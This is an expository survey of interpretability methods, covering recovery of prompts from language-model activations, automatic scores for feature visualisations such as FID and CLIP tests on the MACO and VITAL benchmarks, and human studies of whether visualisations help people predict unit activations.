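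The proof treats the prompts as fixed and the weights as variable. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its activation is w² for one prompt and 3w − 2 for another. The activations are equal only if w is 1 or 2, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value. For a real model, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give at least one pair equal activations also form a set with no volume. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into such a set.

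This is consistent with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding of different reconstructions for one photograph. Their search could vary every pixel freely, whereas prompts are discrete, and each can have its own representation. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that if a search can use arbitrary inputs and not just real text, inputs that nearly reproduce a language model's outputs need not resemble the original either.

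Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two different prompts could still produce identical activations in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no such collisions. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none when they stored the weights with only 4 bits each, but von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found a few after rounding the activations to 4 bits.

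### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT. It needs one layer's activations at every position, not just the last:

1. Run the model on a candidate for the first token and compare its activations with the recorded ones at that position.
2. If they don't match, try another candidate, using the gradient to decide which.
3. When they match, keep the token and move to the next position, with the recovered tokens in front.

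For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, compared with the V^T possible prompts. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. The theorem implies that the last position alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

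In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted an embedding freely, as is done with images, and rounded it to a token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of steps and testing 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. Most errors were on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On the same kind of prompts, SIPIT recovered all the text and was at least 27 times faster. Checking real tokens along the way therefore helps inversion as well as activation maximisation.

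### Information present and information used

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a method fails to read something about the prompt from the last token's activations, the information is still there. Their theorem holds for random weights before training, so even an untrained model's activations retain the whole prompt. Recovering the prompt therefore can't show what a model has learned to use.

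Suppose a layer has two activations: h₁ is 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 0.001 times the number of commas. A later unit computes 3h₁. h₂ gives the exact number of commas, but adding commas never changes the later unit's output. Recovering the text exactly can depend on differences this small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in the collision test were only 0.001 apart.

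The theorem also covers a whole list of activations rather than the activation of one unit. A ReLU unit returns zero for every prompt that doesn't activate it, so those prompts can't be distinguished by its activation. *InversionView* (2024) is more useful for studying one component because it trains a decoder to generate many texts that produce similar activations in that component. Differences among these texts have little effect on the component's activation. Shu's inversion of a GPT-2 feature also targets one component but doesn't produce text.

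Experiments confirm that models can carry information without using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a simple classifier could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, the classifier could read the count, but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, in language models that predict sequences, statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols were easy to read from the activations even when the models seemed to rely on a richer summary of the sequence.

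*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the usual test of whether a model uses some information, which is to remove or change the information and see whether later computations change as expected. The result can depend on the kind of change. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) removed the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and the model's predictions hardly changed. Keeping only those directions ruined the predictions. A steep gradient along a direction therefore doesn't prove that the model needs it.

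The same distinction affects methods that describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild them from the description. Since the activations contain the prompt, a description could help the rebuilding just by restating the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related objection, that the describing model may guess the nearby text without using the activations. A description can also go beyond what the tests support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of activations described as the model's belief that someone is testing it. Activations that only registered the artificial format of the prompt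 would have produced the same experimental results.

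## Automatic tests of discriminativeness and fidelity

Nobody knows what the correct picture of a unit looks like, so a visualisation, unlike a recovered prompt, has no original to match. Researchers therefore score visualisations indirectly, using the target model, other networks or collections of photographs.

### Scores from the target model

The most direct score is the activation that the visualisation reaches, which for an output class is the raw class score, or logit. A high activation shows that the search succeeded, which is a minimum requirement for fidelity, but static easily reaches one too, and so would the donut that activates Geirhos and colleagues' rewired unit. A logit of 12 also means little unless one knows what logits photographs of the class reach. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by bringing every method to about the same activation before scoring image quality.

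Another score is how often the target model puts the picture in the intended class. This tests discriminativeness, since the intended class has to score higher than all the others. For example, Görgün and colleagues ran pictures of a Maltese dog through ResNet50. For MACO's picture, the network's top predictions were "silky terrier" (41%) and "coral reef" (20%). For VITAL's picture, they were "Maltese dog" (98%) and "Lhasa" (1%), almost the same as for a photograph.

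A failure is informative here because it means the picture gives the network more evidence for some other class. Success is weaker evidence, since the "bell pepper" static was also classified correctly. Yin and colleagues' DeepInversion is almost guaranteed to succeed, because its loss includes the target model's classification error.

### Scores from other networks

A transfer test gives a generated picture to classifiers other than the target model and counts how often they choose the intended class. Success suggests that the picture contains features that several networks recognise, not just a pattern that exploits the target model. But these classifiers have usually learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so they may share the target model's shortcuts.

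CLIP learned from images and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels, so it makes a more independent judge. Görgün and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Put each class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a tiger".
2. Turn these phrases into lists of numbers with CLIP's text encoder, and average the 80 lists for each class.
3. Turn the visualisation into a list of the same length with CLIP's image encoder.
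4. Choose the class whose average is most similar to the visualisation's list, by cosine similarity.

Both tests measure how recognisable a picture's subject is to something other than the target model, so they can penalise a faithful picture. If CaffeNet recognises bees by flowers, DiffExplainer's flower pictures accurately show what CaffeNet uses, but CLIP would probably classify them as flowers and the test would record an error.

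### Distances to real images

Fel and colleagues score a visualisation's plausibility by its distance from the nearest photograph of the class, measured in the activations of a network's intermediate layers. A lower score is better. The score measures realism using a network's activations rather than human judgement, and the two can disagree. Model metamers had nearly the same activations as a natural image, but people couldn't recognise them. A copy of one of those photographs would get a perfect score of zero.

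Görgün and colleagues made a similar comparison by eye, plotting the features of generated pictures and photographs of five dog breeds in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. VITAL's pictures were in the middle of the right clusters, as one would expect, because VITAL matches averages over photographs. The Fourier method's pictures were all at a single point far from any photograph. DeepInversion's pictures were also in the right clusters, although the dogs in them were hard to recognise.

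The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images. A fixed network, often the classifier Inception, turns each image into a list of features. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) defines the distance for the case where both collections of features follow multivariate Gaussian distributions:

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^(1/2))

Here μ and A are the mean and covariance of the visualisations' features, ν and B are those of the photographs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for photographs, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for visualisations. The FID is then 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. If another network computes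 the same feature but with values ten times as large, the FID for the same images becomes 425, so FID values from different networks are not on the same scale.

FID also depends on the number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found a strong bias even with 10,000 images, with an estimate of about 8.1 still falling towards zero. The bias differs between image generators, so it doesn't cancel out in comparisons. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019), the ranking of two generators of identical design reversed as the number of images changed. According to *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020), FID's inventors recommend more than 2,048 images. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that the particular copy of Inception and the resizing method also affect the result.

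FID measures the realism and variety of a collection of images. If it is computed over all classes together, it can't test discriminativeness, because swapping the labels of the "goose" and "volcano" pictures wouldn't change the score.

### The MACO benchmark

Fel and colleagues made 500 class visualisations for each of three target models: ViT, a vision transformer; FlexiViT, a variant that can use different patch sizes; and ResNetV2, a convolutional network. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and a search over pixels, both of which used ten kinds of random transformation. They left out methods with a learned image prior, which would inevitably score better on realism.

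| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class photographs: MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Fourier method | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Pixel search | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID: MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| Fourier method | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Pixel search | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Recognition by six other classifiers, average: MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Fourier method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

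MACO came first on every measure, and each of the six classifiers recognised its pictures more often than the Fourier method's for all three target models. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On ResNetV2, other classifiers recognised MACO's pictures more than twice as often, but its FID was only about 5 points lower. A gap that small could easily come from FID's small-sample bias, since 500 images are far fewer than its inventors recommend. FID usually uses 2,048 Inception features, but 500 images can vary in at most 499 directions, so the estimated covariance is zero in most directions.

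Fel and colleagues call each score insufficient by itself, and acknowledge that a picture that reveals a spurious feature might score worse.

### Activation against realism

Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one after another, using FlexiViT as the target model:

| | Distance to class photographs | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
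| Also without the random crop | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Also without the noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Removing the crop and then the noise more than doubled the logit, from 5.05 to 11.7, but worsened both measures of realism. The search finds higher activations when they don't have to stay high under random changes to the image, but the resulting images look less like photographs. Ranking by logit alone would therefore put MACO without crops or noise above the full version.

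The trade-off isn't strict, since full MACO beats the full Fourier method on all three measures. But the table also shows that this advantage doesn't come from the fixed magnitudes alone. When the crop and noise are removed from both methods, leaving MACO with only its fixed magnitudes, its FID is 325, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 313, though its distance to class photographs is still a little better. Fel and colleagues note that MACO benefits more from random transformations than the Fourier method does, which seems to explain most of its lead in FID.

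The distances in this table can't be compared with those in the benchmark, where MACO scored 1,473 on the same target model.

### The VITAL benchmark

Görgün and colleagues made three pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For ResNet50, the results were:

| | Target model picks the right class | CLIP picks the right class | Right class in CLIP's top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% | 422 |
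| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% | 361 |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 124 |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | 92.2% | – |

VITAL and DeepInversion score about the same with the target model, but CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures more than twice as often. The two rows for DeepInversion show that a high score with the target model can mean little. ResNet50 recognised every picture, whether DeepInversion made them singly or in batches of 64, but CLIP recognised six times as many when they were made in batches. A single image can't match the stored statistics of a whole training set well. Even batches of 64 are far smaller than those Yin and colleagues used, so the results may still understate what DeepInversion can do. Plug-In Inversion, another method in the comparison,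 also scored 100% with ConvNeXt as the target model but only 2% with CLIP.

VITAL's lead with CLIP holds for the other target models too:

| Target model | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

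For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs. The pictures can't be more realistic than photographs, so the recognition rate must also depend on something other than realism. A picture that combines the typical features of a class is probably easier to recognise than an average photograph, which may show the object small, half hidden or next to other things.

FID needs the most caution here, because VITAL optimises something very close to it. For ResNet50, FID uses the average of each of the last block's channels over all positions. VITAL matches the sorted values in each of those channels to reference values. An average doesn't depend on order, so a picture that matched perfectly would also have the average features of its reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. DeepInversion has a similar advantage,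 since it matches means and variances. It gets an even lower FID than VITAL, although CLIP recognises far fewer of its pictures.

Görgün and colleagues say they computed their main FID values from ResNet50's features. But for the other target models, those values are identical to the ones their longer table gives for each target model's own features. The choice of features can reverse a ranking. For DenseNet121, VITAL has a better (lower) FID than DeepInversion with ResNet50's features (79 versus 93), but a worse one with DenseNet121's own (0.27 versus 0.20). For ConvNeXt, MACO does better than the Fourier method with ResNet50's features (370 versus 454), but worse with ConvNeXt's own (63 versus 60).

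MACO's FID scores of 313 in its own paper and 361 in Görgün and colleagues' are similar only by coincidence. The first is computed from Inception's features and the second from ResNet50's, with different numbers of images and different target models.

### Scores for inner units

An inner unit has no class label, so CLIP and other classifiers have no right answer to find. Görgün and colleagues adapted two scores that Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, had proposed for a different purpose, which was to check written descriptions of neurons. CoSy gives the description to a text-to-image model, then compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of varied photographs:

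- AUC is the share of pairs, with one image from each set, in which the generated image activates the neuron more. A score of 0.5 is chance.
- MAD is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues tested the scores on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are known. Across four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct class name and 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. *LINE* (2026) still uses both scores for neuron descriptions.

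Görgün and colleagues replaced the generated images with visualisations and the control set with the 50 photographs that activate the unit most. The scores therefore measure whether the visualisations activate the unit more than the best photographs do, rather than more than ordinary ones. Suppose three visualisations activate a unit at 7, 10.5 and 12.5. If five ordinary photographs activate it at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, the AUC is 1 and the MAD is 9. If the controls are instead the photographs that activate the unit most, at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the same visualisations get an AUC of 0.53 and a MAD of 0.

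| 90 inner units of ResNet50 | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

VITAL's pictures activate the units about as strongly as the photographs that activate them most. VITAL's loss is designed to produce roughly this result, so it is more a check that the optimisation worked than an independent test. Kopf and colleagues raise a similar concern about INVERT, a description method that optimises AUC and may therefore have an advantage when methods are scored by AUC.

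A higher score isn't always better either, because an image of static that produced an extreme activation would get an AUC of 1. These scores also don't measure discriminativeness between units. A picture could activate every unit in the layer and still score well, which Erhan and colleagues' test on the other units would have detected.

The other two rows are odd because both methods try to maximise activation, yet in about three quarters of the comparisons MACO's pictures activated a unit less than its top-activating photographs did. The crop and the noise reduce activation somewhat, as the ablation showed, but these runs may also not show MACO at its best.

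### Do classifiers recognise MACO's pictures or not?

In Fel and colleagues' paper, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the pictures that MACO made for ResNetV2. In Görgün and colleagues' paper, ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the pictures that MACO made for ResNet50 itself. One would expect the reverse, because a network should respond to pictures made for it at least as readily as other networks do.

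| | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | ResNetV2 | ResNet50 |
| Classifier | Six other networks | The target model |
| Number of pictures | 500 | Three per class, 1,000 classes |
| Picture size | 512 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Optimiser | NAdam | Adam |
| Transformations for the Fourier method | Ten kinds | MACO's crop and noise |

The results depend heavily on the target model. With Görgün and colleagues' settings, the target model recognised between 9% (DenseNet121) and 66% (ConvNeXt) of MACO's pictures. ResNetV2 and ResNet50 are related designs, but they order the operations in each block differently and have different weights, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

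Picture size probably matters too. During the search, MACO feeds the network enlarged crops rather than the whole picture. If a crop is a quarter as wide as the picture, an object that fills the crop appears at only a quarter of that size when the network later classifies the whole picture. In a 224-pixel picture, such a crop is also only 56 pixels wide, which leaves little room for detail. The official code defaults to much larger pictures. DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, which documents the TensorFlow version, lists a default of 512 pixels, with crops that shrink from 50% to 5% of the picture. Serre Lab's *Horama*, the PyTorch version, uses 1,000 pixels and crops of 20% to 25%, so each crop is about as large as the network's usual 224-pixel input.

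Görgün and colleagues also tried MACO at 1,024 pixels. They found those pictures easier to read, but ResNet50 recognised only 2.1% of them. This fits the idea that objects become too small when the network is given the whole picture. But that idea doesn't explain the high scores in Fel and colleagues' paper unless their six classifiers were given only part of each picture. Fel and colleagues cut out the central 299 pixels to compute FID, and doing the same for the transfer test would have enlarged the objects. Görgün and colleagues instead attribute MACO's failures to irrelevant features in its pictures that mislead the network.

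The two figures don't contradict each other, because the two papers didn't measure the same thing. Both papers report that MACO improves on the Fourier method. In Görgün and colleagues' runs, CLIP recognised MACO's pictures more often than the Fourier method's for all five target models, and the target models themselves did so in all cases but DenseNet121. It is still unclear how recognisable MACO's pictures are in absolute terms, and therefore how far ahead VITAL is. VITAL's lead of 66.6% to 12.9% with CLIP seems too large to come from settings alone, but some of it may. Running MACO's official code on the same ResNet50, and classifying both whole pictures and crops, would show how much.

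### Fidelity or only realism

FID, the distance to class photographs, transfer and CLIP test realism or recognisability, not fidelity directly. A photograph of a goose, picked by its label without running the target model, would do well on all four (on FID, as part of a varied collection), even though it contains no information about the network. Transfer and CLIP also test discriminativeness, but by the standards of other networks. They help with fidelity mainly indirectly, because a poor result warns that a picture may be static that only one network responds to.

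The activation, the target model's classification and the CoSy scores do depend on how the target model responds to the picture, so they are relevant to fidelity. They are better at exposing failures than at confirming success. If ResNet50 classifies MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, the picture is flawed as an explanation of the "Maltese dog" unit. But the photograph of the goose would probably pass these tests too.

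None of the measures penalises irrelevant content. For the unit that responds to birds and ignores branches, adding a branch to a picture of a bird leaves the activation unchanged, CLIP probably still classifies the image as a bird, and the FID score may even improve if most photographs of birds include a branch. The localisation tests for guided feature inversion at least check where an explanation points, but they compare it with outlines people drew around objects, not with the evidence the network used. Erasing the branch and measuring the activation again would show that the branch doesn't affect the unit, but neither benchmark includes such a test.

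## Tests with people

Researchers make visualisations for people to look at, so the most direct test is whether people learn anything from them. Someone who has seen a good explanation of a unit should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

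The second term matters because people can often guess correctly from the new images alone. Suppose people choosing between two images get 67% right after seeing a visualisation, but would have got 60% right without it. The visualisation contributed only 7 percentage points, although their score is 17 points above random guessing.

It is easier to ask people what a visualisation shows or how clear it is, but this tests whether they recognise its subject, not whether the subject matters to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues rewired a classifier so that a unit's visualisation showed a donut. People would recognise the donut and wrongly predict that photographs of donuts activate the unit.

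### Choosing which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict the activations of channels inside the classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little, and chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel more. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method.

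| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, repeated | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the synthetic images helped a lot. The photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped even more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident.

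The choice of participants or channels doesn't seem to explain this. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

The comparison may favour photographs, because the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend it by arguing that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images, and that advocates of synthetic images claim these images show more precisely what a unit responds to. That is a fair defence if the goal is prediction, but participants can also choose correctly by noticing things that merely accompany the cause. If a unit responds to birds and most of its reference photographs show a bird on a branch, a participant who looks for branches will often be right,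 because the new photograph that activates the unit probably contains a branch too.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A harder question is which part of an image the unit responds to. If a photograph shows both a bird and a branch, a participant who understands the unit should know that covering the bird will lower the activation more. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), the same research group turned this into a test with 323 crowdsourced participants:

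1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1.
2. Make two copies and cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. In one copy the square goes where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it leaves the activation highest.
3. Show a participant both copies and ask which one activates the unit more.

Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method;
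- nine photographs that strongly activate the unit;
- five such photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the unit;
- no references.

The main analysis used 50 participants for each kind of reference, all of whom had passed attention checks. They chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images (the abstract gives 68%), 60% with no references, and 66 to 67% with the other kinds. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest.

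The researchers also tried simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Participants who saw the references therefore did about four percentage points better than these rules. Two of the researchers took the test as experts and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdsourced participants.

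Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier task, perhaps because things that accompany the cause no longer help when both copies come from the same photograph. Synthetic images should have done better than photographs here, but they didn't. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points for each group, though, so the test would probably have missed a true difference of two or three points. A square of fixed size is also a crude way to remove a feature, since it can cover too much or too little.

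People's accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference. For most units they did only slightly better than chance, whatever they saw, but for a few they did well with every kind of reference. One of these easier units seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a combination that was easy to see in both the references and the covered photographs. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

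### Nine networks and a slightly harder choice

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task, choosing between two photographs, with nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were somewhat harder. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images wherever the researchers compared the two. The researchers had less evidence for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to make visualisations for these networks.

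One of the nine networks was a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. This training should make it harder for a search to raise the activation with static. The synthetic images for this network were more helpful than those for an ordinary ResNet50, but still far less helpful than photographs.

The accuracy of 80% also depended on an easy choice, between the photographs that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder for two networks. They took the stronger photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations and the weaker one from a similarly less extreme position. Accuracy then dropped sharply with photographs as explanations, and fell close to chance with synthetic images.

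This would be an unfair test if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another just below it. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this possibility because the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But the DINOv3 feature that responds to tennis courts at moderate activations and tennis balls at high ones could also have a smooth distribution, so a smooth taper doesn't rule it out. Either way, people learned little from references at the top of the range about photographs slightly below it.

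### Succeeding by elimination

Another difficulty is that participants can use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two new photographs without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the references include corn, a participant can rule out a new photograph that also shows corn.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored clearly above chance, with 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

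Using the new baselines can change how networks compare. Zimmermann and colleagues found an accuracy of 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet50 is about 23 points above its own.

However, elimination doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants couldn't use elimination, but photographs still led by nine points.

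### An automatic stand-in for human judgement

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for an automatic substitute for these tests.

An early attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), gave the same choices to a simple model that compares images by LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. The model was fairly good at predicting which photograph people had chosen, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (chance is 0.5), but only in the first two blocks of ResNet50, where units tend to respond to colours and textures.

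Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this idea into the machine interpretability score, which replaces the participant with a measure of similarity between pairs of images. A unit scores high if resemblance to the references is enough to identify the new photograph that activates it strongly. The score correlates strongly with people's accuracy and, according to the project's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, ranks the networks in the same order as people's answers do. The workshop version of the paper reports that a new experiment with people confirmed predictions made with the score.

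A score that correlates strongly with average accuracy can be used to predict which units people will find easy, but not necessarily each answer they will give. LPIPS passed that stricter test only in part. The score could also match the human results for the wrong reason, because elimination inflates those results.

The score is useful for comparing units and networks. According to Colin and colleagues, it showed that the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of very hard-to-interpret units. It can't yet be used to rank visualisation methods such as MACO and VITAL, because the researchers validated it on photographs. That would first require evidence that the similarity measure matches people's judgements of synthetic pictures.

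### MACO and the covering task

All of these synthetic images came from Olah and colleagues' method or close variants of it. Fel and colleagues used the covering task to test MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency. They kept results from 174 people after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, images from the Fourier method, or nothing. The units were 19 output classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

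In a pilot with the original placement of the squares, people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log-odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and adding 0.92 to their logarithm multiplies them by about 2.5. The last column of the table below shows what each difference would mean for someone who would be right 60% of the time without any images.

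| Images shown | Log-odds compared with no images | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without the transparency map | 0.92 | 79% |
| MACO with the transparency map | 0.69 | 75% |
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 66% |

MACO helped significantly more than either the Fourier method or no images. The transparency map made no significant difference. The Fourier method didn't differ significantly from no images, and Fel and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help people understand deeper networks. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the estimated effect is positive and, at this starting point, about as large as the seven-point gain in the 2021 study. The experiment may have been too small to confirm a gain of that size.

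The result for MACO is clear, and it concerns prediction, not just appearance. But the test used output classes, which makes the result less informative than it could have been. Someone who recognises a peacock in the visualisation can choose the copy in which more of the peacock is visible, so a picture can improve predictions just by being recognisable. The word "peacock" might have worked just as well, but no group saw the class names. No group saw photographs either. A test on inner units would show more, because an inner unit has no name to recognise.

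### VITAL's ratings, descriptions and predictions

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which matches the activations of real images. The first had 58 volunteers and three parts:

1. Participants saw a class name and rated how well each picture fitted it, from 1 to 5.
2. They saw photographs that strongly activate an inner unit and rated how well VITAL's and MACO's pictures matched them.
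3. They saw a picture with no other information and described it in a word or a short phrase. A text encoder then measured how close the description was to the class name, which participants hadn't seen.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and the lowest 5% of its pictures had a similarity of nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

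The free descriptions are the strongest evidence here, because participants had no hints about the answer. Görgün and colleagues point out that a class name tells participants what to look for. The second part favours VITAL in a different way, because VITAL builds its picture to match the activations of patches that strongly activate the unit, and participants then judged how closely the picture resembled images of that kind. A collage of the same patches would presumably have scored higher.

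None of the three parts required a prediction about the unit. The second study did. It gave 42 people the covering task for four output classes and nine inner units of ResNet50:

| Method | Correct, output classes | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL again comes first, or joint first. But all the scores, even the Fourier method's, are far above the 67% of the 2021 study, so this task must have been much easier. This test had no control group that saw no pictures, so we can't tell how much any of the pictures helped. In the pilot for MACO, people reached 83% without pictures.

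The differences are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on the classes and eight on the inner units. Thirteen units is also a small sample, given how much accuracy varied between units in the earlier studies.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

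In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. Neither task involved choosing between two images.

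The clicks are predictions about a new image, and participants cannot answer by eliminating a wrong alternative. Clicks are scored from 0 to 100, and a click on a spot of average activity for that image scores 50. The descriptions are closer to a test of recognition. One measure compares them with parts of the same nine photographs that participants had just seen, so it can show that a description fits those examples but not that it would hold for others. Another measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are.

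| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

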